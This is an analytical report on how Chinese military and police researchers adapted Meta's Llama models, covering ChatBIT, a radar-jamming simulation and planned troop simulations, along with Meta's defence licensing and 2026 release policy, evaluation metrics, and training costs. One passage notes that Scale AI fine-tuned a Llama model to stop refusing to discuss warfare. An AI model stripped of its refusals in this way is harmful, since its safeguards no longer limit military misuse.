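N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, raised a problem that would remain even if the model improved. Specialists would notice a wrong answer but have little need to ask the question, while people without their training might ask it and believe the reply. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, worried that planners who consulted the tool would bypass their legal obligations. She pointed out that simply choosing a guided bomb doesn't mean fewer civilians will be harmed.

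Tadross told DefenseScoop that avoiding these technologies was riskier than adopting them "in a measured and responsible way". He expected them to let fewer headquarters staff work through more data and reach decisions faster. Critics worry about much the same change, because the staff replaced may be the ones who would have caught the software's mistakes. Bryant described targeting as the work of a team of experts who converge on a decision. The risk seems much smaller in aircraft maintenance, where a technician can check the advice against the aircraft.

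AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) objected instead that the decision creates a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Clegg had credited thousands of developers around the world with improving open-source products, and some of them may not want to help an army. His post also notes that the US military has relied on open-source software for decades, which is a possible answer to the objection. People who contribute to Linux accept much the same use of their work, but Llama's users had agreed to terms that ruled out military use.

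### Allies, purchasing and deployment

In September 2025 Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, extended the defence exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. He wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government.

The same month, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, added Llama to OneGov, its programme for negotiating on behalf of all agencies. Llama had no price to negotiate, and GSA (2025) described its role as checking that the models met federal requirements and giving agencies a consistent way to get them. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) likewise emphasised that agencies could build on the models for free.

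There is less evidence of actual military use. Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped in developing tools for the US military, but the one project he described was a pilot with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, meant to demonstrate faster equipment repairs. Tadross would not tell DefenseScoop which units or classified networks had Defense Llama. This evidence of use is stronger than any published for ChatBIT, but most of it comes from the companies that supply the technology.

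Offering a free model that agencies could run themselves evidently did not make Meta the government's main AI supplier, and the Pentagon's larger AI purchases went to its competitors. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department had picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for important national security missions. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's internal AI portal in August 2026. GSA also began the next phase of OneGov with a competitor, announcing a 27-month deal for discounted access to ChatGPT that was due to start on 1 October 2026.

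### Meta's release policy in 2026

Kaplan's extension and the OneGov arrangement both concern Llama, but Meta has since put its main effort into a new family of models called Muse. Its releases in 2026 were a mixture of open and closed:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | Open |
| 12 October | Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed |
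| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed launch in April a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta resumed open releases with Muse Glimmer, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted, and then released the much larger Muse Spark Open.

Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model when it came out. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, and Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a later version. Three days before the release, Meta had launched Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Meta still publishes strong models but keeps its strongest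 closed, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

The model Meta did publish is far more powerful than LLaMA-13B, the one behind ChatBIT. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the new model's size as 816 billion parameters, about sixty times as many as LLaMA-13B, though it uses only 42 billion at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktops, so a military office could use it without a data centre or an outside connection.

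Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it and reported that it met the company's release thresholds. The training may make misuse harder for a casual user, but it is unlikely to stop an army, since Scale AI had already trained a Llama model to stop refusing to discuss warfare. In its announcement, PyTorch advertises support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open, the same two kinds of training that Scale AI used.

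The licence may matter even less for the Muse models than it did for Llama. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Muse Glimmer came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict military use. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, and its announcement mentions limited commercial terms but not military use.

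Alexandr Wang, who launched Defense Llama as head of Scale AI and once called himself a "China hawk", is now in charge of Meta's AI. Kitson reported that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced models, and that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open.

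## What the Llama-based military projects built and measured

By late 2024, the ChatBIT team had built a model and tested it on written questions, and the AVIC team had run its model in a simulation. The NORINCO and police work seems to have consisted mostly of plans. None of the four projects is known to have entered service.

| Project | Model | Task | Published result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
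| ChatBIT | LLaMA-13B | Answering military questions | 1.6 to 3.2 points above Vicuna-13B on word overlap | Experiment on written questions |
| AVIC | Llama 2 with reinforcement learning | Jamming enemy radar | Reward scores up by about 25 to 31 per cent | Experiment in simulation |
| NORINCO | Llama 2 70B | Directing simulated troops | None reported | Proposal |
| Yueqing police | Llama, version unclear | Sorting and summarising police reports | None reported | Proposal under study |

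### How the ChatBIT team built its model

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fluently as true ones. They wrote that the models researchers were using hallucinated too badly for direct use in military open-source intelligence, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online. A foreign analyst could probably have found most of the same material, so the team's contribution was gathering it and turning it into training data.

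This number of records was normal for a chatbot built on LLaMA, though Meta's Joelle Pineau called it a drop in the ocean. Vicuna-13B, the model the team chose for comparison, had fewer. Its makers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the launch post by a group from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities.

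That training took one day on eight A100 chips and cost about $300. Those 192 chip-hours are about one seven-hundredth of the 135,000 that LMSYS gives for training LLaMA-13B itself. The ChatBIT team had a dataset of similar size, so its computing bill was probably also tiny, and collecting and cleaning the records may well have cost more. LMSYS had also published its training code, so anyone starting from LLaMA in 2023 could copy a working method.

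Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, mainly memory, by training only the thin grids of numbers added to the model. Stored at two bytes each, 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes. Ordinary fine-tuning also stores several working values for every parameter it changes, which brings the total to roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 208 gigabytes, so it needs several chips.

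With LoRA, only the added numbers need those working values. If the added numbers make up 0.3 per cent of the model, they need less than one gigabyte of memory, and the whole job can fit on a single A100. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had incorporated "their own parameters" into Llama, which may be a loose description of the same technique.

### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military knowledge questions, using two kinds of automatic score. Both count the words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

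BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation, measures how much of the model's answer also occurs in the reference. It takes the share of matching single words, $p_1$, and the shares of matching runs of two, three and four words, $p_2$ to $p_4$, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

$B$ is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference, and equals 1 when the lengths match.

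ROUGE, designed for summaries, usually measures how much of the reference text appears in the model's answer. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose a tester asks what powers the American carrier Nimitz, and the reference answer is "The aircraft carrier Nimitz runs on two nuclear reactors". One model gives the wrong number of reactors, perhaps by confusing the ship with the older carrier Enterprise, which had eight, while another gives the right facts in different words.

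| Answer | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The aircraft carrier Nimitz runs on eight nuclear reactors" | No | 66.1 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| "Nimitz gets its power from a pair of reactors" | Yes | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 22.2 |

The wrong answer matches eight of the nine words in the reference and six of the eight pairs of adjacent words. The right answer shares only "Nimitz" and "reactors" with the reference and has no matching pair, so it scores zero under the basic BLEU formula.

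The scores are more informative than this over many questions, since a model with accurate information about the subject tends to use the same names and technical terms as the reference answers. But a misplaced "the" lowers the score at least as much as a wrong date or a missing "not", which are the errors that matter most in intelligence work.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These scores must be on a scale of 0 to 100, because such leads would be impossible on the other common scale, 0 to 1. The abstract gives only the leads and not the scores, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was. A lead of 2.39 points would be an improvement of about 48 per cent over a BLEU score of 5, but only about 6 per cent over a score of 40.

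The scores show that ChatBIT's wording was somewhat closer to the reference answers. Training on military dialogues would be expected to have that effect whether or not the model had become more truthful, so the scores don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, in their Chinese abstract, that ChatBIT gives "more accurate and more reliable information". If the team wrote its test questions in the same style as its training records, ChatBIT would have had a further advantage. The team had identified hallucination as the problem but used a test that barely detects it. Having specialists mark each answer true or false would have been slower but would have tested accuracy much more directly.

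The paper's sample answers are slightly better evidence, because they concern content. According to Cheung, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also explained in depth how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, where Vicuna's answer was superficial. But the developers picked both examples themselves. The information in the first could also easily have been in records collected from the internet, in which case ChatBIT only had to reproduce it.

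Two years later, engineers at AVIC's Chengdu institute warned in a June 2026 paper that language models hallucinate, inventing aircraft specifications and getting radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*.

### Two chatbots with the same base

Vicuna and the team's chatbot were both built on LLaMA-13B, so the experiment compared their fine-tuning data and methods. It can't show whether LLaMA-13B was a better or worse base than the other models available to the team.

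Vicuna was also a weak baseline if the test was in Chinese, as the paper's subject and sample questions suggest. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, reported that Vicuna-13B scored 32.8 per cent and the original LLaMA-13B 28.5 per cent on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Baichuan was promoting a rival product, but the low scores are plausible for models trained on so little Chinese. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues should have beaten Vicuna, and its lead of two or three points was small.

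The abstract doesn't mention a comparison between ChatBIT and a Chinese base model fine-tuned on the same records and given the same questions, which the team would have needed to find out how much the project gained from using Llama. It also doesn't mention a test of LLaMA-13B without the new data, which would have shown how much of ChatBIT's performance came from Meta's work and how much from the team's.

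### The "90 per cent of GPT-4" claim

Some news reports said ChatBIT performed about 90 per cent as well as GPT-4, then one of the best models. The figure dates from Vicuna's launch in March 2023, and it was not originally about ChatBIT or a comparison with GPT-4.

LMSYS had prepared 80 questions in eight categories, such as role play, coding and rough numerical estimates, and collected answers from five chatbots. For each question, GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answer with one rival's and gave each a mark out of ten. Vicuna's marks totalled 638, or 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. It came closer to Google's Bard, scoring 655.5 to 664. GPT-4 did not compete, and ChatGPT at the time ran by default on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model.

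LMSYS put an asterisk beside the 90 per cent figure in its post and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers to coding and maths questions. Vicuna's total score ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 was judging alongside it. Because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, it had presumably picked up their style, which may have raised its marks even where the content was worse.

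The phrase "Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the post's title is easy to misread. GPT-4 was the judge and ChatGPT the standard of comparison, but Cheung, citing the post, wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed "some other AI models" that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as "ChatGPT-4". They referred to several competitors instead of one, but still applied the figure to the competitors and not to ChatBIT. EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024) also applied it to the competitors.

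Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied Vicuna's figure, about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, to ChatBIT. The article attributed the figure to one of the papers behind the Reuters story, but the ChatBIT abstract doesn't contain it. The mistake may have come from inferring that ChatBIT must be at least 90 per cent as good as GPT-4 because it beat Vicuna. That would follow only if both comparisons used the same test, but Vicuna's 92 per cent came from general questions marked by GPT-4, while ChatBIT's lead came from military questions scored by word overlap.

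Pomfret and Pang also wrote that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The abstract does list the measures, however, and they make the reported performance less impressive.

### Radar jamming in simulation

AVIC's study, on radar jamming, was closer to combat than ChatBIT was. A jammer protects an aircraft by drowning out an enemy radar or filling its screen with false targets, and the pilot or a computer must keep choosing which signals to send. Engineers can train software to make these choices through reinforcement learning, in which a program called an "agent" tries actions in a simulator and receives points for good results.

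In the AVIC system, as Cheung describes it, Llama 2 worked at the upper level and chose the settings for disrupting the radar, while reinforcement learning agents made quick adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. Cheung also cites the paper for its use of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to prefer the better ones. In one simulation, the combined system raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 per cent.

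The researchers define the reward score, so a 25 per cent increase does not mean that 25 per cent more aircraft would survive. Suppose an agent earns 10 points each time it breaks a radar's lock on the aircraft and loses 1 point for each wasted signal. If it breaks eight locks and wastes 20 signals, it scores 60. If it then breaks eight locks but wastes only four signals, it scores 76, a gain of 27 per cent. Cheung reports that the real system both jammed more successfully and took fewer ineffective actions, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

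The South China Morning Post almost certainly covered the same paper as Cheung's source, since the journal, month and subject match. Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* described work by AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and reported that the system outperformed both reinforcement learning and experienced human experts in tests. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* places the study in the Journal of Detection & Control on 24 October 2024, but does not mention Llama.

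According to The Decoder, the reinforcement learning component analyses the drone's sensor data, and the system converts the results into numerical parameters and then into ordinary language for the language model. The model outputs a decision in words, which the system translates into commands for the jammer. The Decoder reports that the system can adapt its attack up to ten times a second.

That speed is easier to believe if, as Cheung describes, the reinforcement learning agents handle the real-time adjustments, because running a large language model ten times a second on board an aircraft would be a serious engineering problem. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military* lists chip production and miniaturisation among the remaining obstacles and notes that the researchers called the work experimental.

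EurAsian Times contrasts the system's ten decisions a second with one or two for a human expert, but almost any software would be faster than a person, and fast decisions can be bad ones. A simulated enemy is also more predictable than a real one. Chen called this the first publicly disclosed research to apply language models directly to weapons, which may be right as a description of its aim, but the public accounts describe no flight test. The paper's title, as Cheung translates it, refers to training strategies for "self-defense jamming", which is milder than the press descriptions of drones attacking enemy radar.

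If the baseline was reinforcement learning alone, as seems likely, the 25 to 31 per cent gain came from adding a language model. This is better evidence that Llama was useful than anything in the ChatBIT abstract, but it doesn't show that the job required Llama. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, a later paper by Zou, Ding and colleagues, suggests that it didn't, because it used GPT and DeepSeek to coordinate a simulated swarm. Two of its four authors worked at the same Chengdu institute.

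### Simulated troops and police reports

The NORINCO paper, presented at a systems engineering conference in August 2024, is about computer-generated forces, the units that software controls in a military exercise. Programmers traditionally write rules for these units, so officers who train against them can learn to predict what they will do.

Cheung describes a two-level design. At the strategic level, a language model would take in information about the environment and make decisions that fit the mission. At the tactical level, it would supply varied behaviour scripts so the simulated troops could respond to terrain, threats and enemy movements. The team would also use human feedback to train the model.

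Llama 2 70B needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which is more than a single A100 has. This matters less in a training centre than on the front line. Cheung reports no measurements and writes that the approach could "potentially" improve PLA training.

Simulated troops can behave believably and still use poor tactics, so officers who train against them might learn to beat a language model's version of an enemy rather than a real one. To test for this, NORINCO would have had to train real officers against the simulated troops and then check whether they performed better in other exercises.

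NORINCO also used models other than Llama. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 patent application in which a NORINCO institute builds on the Chinese model ChatGLM.

The police work had even less to do with combat. Cheung cites two articles from the summer of 2024, one in a security trade magazine and one in the journal of Zhejiang's police college, which drew on the experience of the force in Yueqing. Llama was meant to pull the important facts out of reports, summarize incidents and sort events by type, so that officers could spend more time on emergencies. The material could include social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records.

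Cheung says this would work "in theory" and gives no figures for time saved or reports misfiled. The plans also include using predictions to decide which incidents police should attend to first. This is much riskier because a bad prediction may send police to the wrong place or person before anyone can notice, whereas an officer can check a summary against the original report.

### From experiment to use

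ChatBIT's developers planned to go beyond question-answering and explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making", according to a passage that Pomfret and Pang quote. The published test did not assess those uses. Planning an operation requires weighing options against an opponent who is trying to mislead you, which is a different skill from recalling facts about an American laboratory. Even for military question-answering, the evidence that ChatBIT was ready consists of word-overlap scores and the developers' own examples.

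Geng Guotong, the ChatBIT author from the AMS information research centre, is the first-named inventor on a related patent application from December 2024. According to Haver, it proposes fine-tuning a general model to read English-language websites and write accurate news briefs in Chinese, and mentions Llama alongside several Chinese models. The application suggests that the centre was still interested in open-source intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the method.

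Haver did not try to verify technical claims like these and warned that organisations that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. She concluded in June 2025 that the PLA was probably starting to use generative AI in intelligence work, and that it was unclear how far the PLA would go.

### The claim about classified training data

Cheung writes that Chinese researchers adapted Llama by, among other things, collecting military dialogues, adding real-time operational data and building datasets "from classified documents". Using classified documents would be one of the most serious findings in the Jamestown report, since it would mean that the PLA had combined an American model with its own secrets.

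The footnote to that sentence cites only an article on large models in "smart policing" by Xu Weijun and two co-authors, published in the trade magazine China Security and Protection in June 2024. A magazine article about policing is weak support for a claim about military secrets. It could describe police files that are closed to the public, or recommend using such data even if no project has done so. The claim also doesn't fit ChatBIT, because Zhang and colleagues collected their records online.

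In November 2023, researchers at the AMS information centre, where Geng worked, listed obstacles to using language models for defence research, according to Haver. One was the difficulty of training the models on state secrets and sensitive intelligence. A model can repeat parts of its training text to anyone who questions it, so a chatbot trained on secret files has to be protected much like the files themselves, and fewer people can be allowed to use it.

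The radar-jamming study is more likely to have used military secrets. The Decoder, summarising the South China Morning Post, reported that the researchers had trained their language model on classified combat logs, weapons inventories and military manuals, most of them in Chinese, as well as technical literature on radar. If this is the Llama 2 paper, as the journal and date suggest, at least one team trained an American model on military secrets.

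## Whether Chinese models could have done the same work at the time

From March to late June 2023, no published Chinese model of LLaMA-13B's size or smaller matched it in English. After that, a team in China could download a domestic model that was about as good in English and much better in Chinese. How much Llama helped ChatBIT's makers therefore depends largely on when they picked it, which was probably during those few months.

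### Llama and its Chinese rivals in 2023

The scores below come from the Chinese developers' own technical reports. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers the models that Zhipu AI built with Tsinghua University. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) covers Baichuan's models, *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) covers Alibaba's, and *Yi* (2024) covers those of the start-up 01.AI. The MMLU test is in English and the C-Eval test is in Chinese, and guessing earns about 25 per cent on either.

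| Release in 2023 | Model | Parameters | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.3 | 28.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| 14 March | ChatGLM-6B | 6 billion | 25.2 | 23.7 | Zeng and colleagues |
| 25 June | ChatGLM2-6B | 6 billion | 45.2 | 51.7 | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | Baichuan-13B | 13 billion | 51.6 | 52.4 | Yang and colleagues |
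| 18 July | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 55.1 | 35.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| September | Baichuan 2-13B | 13 billion | 59.2 | 58.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| September | Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 66.3 | 72.1 | Bai and colleagues |
| November | Yi-34B | 34 billion | 76.3 | 81.4 | *Yi* |

Chinese researchers recognised LLaMA's lead at the time. *C-EVAL*, the paper that introduced the Chinese exam, called LLaMA "probably the best open-weight foundation model so far" because of its English scores. ChatGLM-6B came out 18 days after LLaMA, but it had half as many parameters as LLaMA-13B and did no better than chance on MMLU.

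Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B in August 2022, six months before LLaMA. It had similar ability in English to LLaMA-13B but was ten times the size. In the first LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues listed GLM at 44.8 on MMLU, against 46.9 for LLaMA-13B. In Chinese, GLM-130B was well ahead of even the largest LLaMA, with Huang and colleagues reporting C-Eval scores of 44.0 and 34.7.

At two bytes per parameter, GLM-130B takes up 260 gigabytes, so it needs at least four 80-gigabyte A100 chips, while LLaMA-13B needs one. A well-equipped PLA institute could have used GLM-130B, but it was poorly suited to a small team or to the modest front-line hardware Cheung described.

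LLaMA-13B all but lost its lead on 25 June, when ChatGLM2-6B came within about a point of it on MMLU with half the parameters. In July, Baichuan-13B, which was the same size as LLaMA-13B, beat it by 5 points in English and 24 in Chinese. Later that month, Llama 2 13B beat Baichuan-13B by 3.5 points in English, though it never led in Chinese. Baichuan 2 and Qwen-14B both passed it in English in September.

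The AVIC and NORINCO teams, which used Llama 2, published in the second half of 2024. Good Chinese alternatives had been available for most of a year by then. Yi-34B has about half as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, the version in NORINCO's diagram, but *Yi* reports higher scores for it on both MMLU (76.3 to 69.7) and C-Eval (81.4 to 50.1).

### How far to trust the scores

Every developer in the table had a product to promote, and small changes in a test can move a score by several points. Baichuan reported a C-Eval score of 35.8 for Llama 2 13B, while Alibaba reported 41.4. ChatGLM-6B scored 23.7 in its own developers' report but 38.9 when Huang and colleagues tested it. 01.AI found similar discrepancies, which *Yi* attributes mostly to differences in how prompts are worded, how testers process the answers, and how the model picks its words. A lead of two or three points therefore means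 little. Baichuan-13B's 24-point lead over LLaMA-13B in Chinese is too large to explain this way, especially since ChatGLM2-6B had a similar lead.

A model can also do well on an exam without being generally capable. AquilaChat2-34B, another Chinese model of late 2023, scored 89.4 on the C-Eval exam in one of 01.AI's tests, far above GPT-4's 69.9. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 34.3 to GPT-4's 86.7. Its training data had probably included material very similar to C-Eval. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, advises caution with self-reported scores for reasons like these, but still finds them useful for comparing Chinese models with foreign ones.

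Reasoning matters more than exam knowledge for a job like directing simulated troops, and the published scores conflict on which model reasoned better. *Yi* reports a BBH score of 64.9 for Llama 2 70B, about ten points above Yi-34B's 54.3. But Touvron and colleagues reported 51.2 for the same Llama model in the Llama 2 paper, which would put it slightly behind Yi-34B. NORINCO may or may not have had a sound technical reason to prefer Llama.

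None of these exams tests military knowledge. C-Eval covers 52 subjects, from middle-school geography to professional exams for accountants and doctors, so it is at best a rough guide to how well a model would answer questions about weapons or foreign armies.

### Llama's weakness in Chinese

LLaMA's low Chinese scores are largely due to its mostly English training data, but the model also handles Chinese inefficiently. It reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which includes fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). It breaks any other Chinese character into three or four tokens.

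LLaMA-13B can process about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a passage made entirely of characters missing from its vocabulary could be only 500 to 700 characters long. Ordinary text can be longer because it repeats common characters. Even so, figures from Yang and colleagues imply that Llama 2, whose vocabulary is the same size, needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as Baichuan's first models for the same text. Using more tokens slows a model and leaves less room for the documents an analyst wants it to process.

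Developers could partly fix LLaMA's weak Chinese. One group added about 18,000 Chinese tokens to its vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text. But when Huang and colleagues tested the resulting 13-billion-parameter model, it scored only 29.6 on C-Eval, nine points below ChatGLM-6B. Chinese versions of Llama 2 13B did better, reaching 41.6 and 44.0 in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), but still scored well below Baichuan-13B's 52.4. By the second half of 2023, a team that mainly needed good Chinese could save work by starting from a Chinese model.

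English may have mattered more to the ChatBIT team than to most Chinese developers, because so much public information about the American armed forces is in English. One of the paper's sample questions was about a US Army laboratory. This makes LLaMA-13B a more sensible choice than its scores in Chinese suggest, but only until the summer, when Chinese models caught up in English too.

### When the ChatBIT team probably chose

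Zhang and colleagues used the first LLaMA and compared their model with Vicuna-13B, which came out in March 2023. Llama 2 13B, released on 18 July, was free, the same size and about nine points better on MMLU. A team starting after that date would probably have used it, so Zhang and colleagues most likely chose their model between March and mid-July. During almost exactly that period, no Chinese model of the same size matched LLaMA-13B.

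The inference is uncertain because researchers often stay with a model they know, and this team may have had a copy of LLaMA-13B and working code long before it began on ChatBIT. If the dating is right, it weakens the argument that Llama was irrelevant, at least for ChatBIT, the project that drew the most attention. Meta's defenders pointed to Chinese models of late 2024, but in spring 2023 the team would have had to accept a much weaker small model, find the hardware for GLM-130B, or wait.

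The ChatBIT team would not have had to wait long for a Chinese model. Baichuan-13B was available by July 2023, and the ChatBIT paper did not appear until the first half of 2024. The team could also have switched models partway through, because its 100,000 dialogue records would have worked with any base model. Vicuna's makers had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B in a day for about $300, so repeating the work on Baichuan-13B should have cost little more than that, plus some staff time. Using Llama therefore probably gave the team a head start of a few months, which it did not use to publish quickly.

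### What it would have cost to train a substitute

The team's other option in the spring of 2023 was to train a base model itself. Touvron and colleagues report that the final training run of LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours on A100 chips. If renting an A100 costs one to two dollars an hour, that run would cost about $135,000 to $270,000.

This is a trivial amount for the Chinese state. The central government budgeted about 371 billion yuan (roughly $52 billion) for science and technology in 2024, and the higher estimate is about 0.0005% of that. A single contractor could have afforded it too. According to Haver, the software company TRS, which probably supplies the PLA, earned $3.4 million from its open-source intelligence business in 2024.

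But it was a lot of money for six researchers whose paper lists a single grant. On a university server with eight A100s, the run would have taken nearly two years. Llama may have made the project possible for this team even if it saved the Chinese state almost nothing.

The price of the final run also leaves out most of the development work. Meta's researchers estimated that they used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the four LLaMA models, or roughly 7.5 million chip-hours. The four final runs took only 1.8 million of these, and the rest presumably went on experiments, failed runs and idle time. Including LLaMA-13B's share of those other hours roughly quadruples its cost.

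| Model and work included | A100 hours | Cost at $1 to $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, final run only | 135,168 | $135,000 to $270,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, with its share of other computing | about 570,000 | $570,000 to $1.1 million |
| Llama 2 70B, final run only | 1,720,320 | $1.7 million to $3.4 million |

A Chinese team would also have needed suitable text to train on. 01.AI found an unusually large amount of pornography and gambling content on Chinese web pages. Ordinary filters could not remove all of it, so the company trained additional programs to screen the pages. Staff might have been even harder to find. The Baichuan 2 report has 55 authors, and few people had already trained a large model in early 2023.

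A company with the staff and the chips could train a model fairly quickly. Baichuan had a cluster of 1,024 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the speed Baichuan reported, one training run of its second 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about thirteen days. Baichuan then let anyone download the results. After that, the PLA could get a model without using Llama or paying to train its own, so Llama could save it almost no money.

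### What military developers used side by side

Military-linked developers in 2023 and 2024 treated Llama as one of several options. In the Recorded Future study, Haver found references to Llama in several PLA patent applications, often alongside Chinese models. The table lists these references together with Haver's evidence on NORINCO and on DataExa, a Xiamen company that sells intelligence software to the PLA.

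| Date | Developer | Purpose | Foreign models named | Chinese models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | DataExa | Tianji, a "military large model" | Llama, BLOOM | ChatGLM |
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Datasets of political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo | None reported |
| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Intelligence summaries | Llama, GPT-4, Claude, Gopher, Chinchilla and others | ChatGLM-6B, Qwen-VL, two Baidu models |
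| September 2024 | DataExa | Fine-tuning a military model | None reported | Qwen |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite data | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | None reported |
| October 2024 | NORINCO institute | A model for all stages of intelligence work | None reported | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Chinese briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM | ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

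Tianji is the closest match to ChatBIT because it included a chatbot for intelligence analysts and DataExa, a military supplier, was developing it at around the same time. In October 2023, DataExa announced that it had built Tianji on a platform that included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM. In video of the product from November 2023, the intelligence chatbot appears to run on ChatGLM. DataExa therefore had access to Llama but apparently chose a Chinese model for the same kind of work.

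One promotional video is limited evidence, and DataExa may have used Llama in parts of Tianji that the video did not show. A company selling to the PLA also has an obvious reason to show a Chinese model. But the choice made technical sense. ChatGLM3-6B, which Zhipu released on 27 October 2023, has about half as many parameters as Llama 2 13B but scored well above it on both MMLU (61.4) and C-Eval (69.0).

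The NORINCO institute's plan was much more ambitious than ChatBIT. Its patent application proposes fine-tuning a ChatGLM-based military model on public sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. The developers would turn this material into nine datasets and have military specialists check some training examples. Although the application does not show that the institute built the system, it shows that arms-industry engineers considered a Chinese model good enough for a broader intelligence role than anyone had published for Llama.

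The patent applications are weaker evidence of which models the PLA ran. Applicants often list many models so that a patent will cover more versions of an invention. The application from the AMS Systems Engineering Institute names Gopher and Chinchilla, two Google DeepMind models that Touvron and colleagues described as not publicly available. The institute is very unlikely to have used those, so its mention of Llama is little evidence that it used Llama.

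The War Research Institute's application discusses using OpenAI's API to fine-tune a model, which suggests that some PLA researchers would consider a closed American model when the data were public. They could not use one for secret material, so a closed model is only a partial substitute for open weights.

### Use, need and convenience

The application from the National University of Defense Technology shows most clearly that using Llama did not mean a project needed it. It proposes software that takes requests in ordinary language and works out how to process satellite data to answer them, and it refers repeatedly to Llama 2 7B. Alibaba had released Qwen-7B a year before the application. Bai and colleagues reported that Qwen-7B scored 58.2 on MMLU and 63.5 on C-Eval, against 46.8 and 32.5 for Llama 2 7B. If the university had wanted the best small model for Chinese users, it would not have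 chosen Llama 2 7B.

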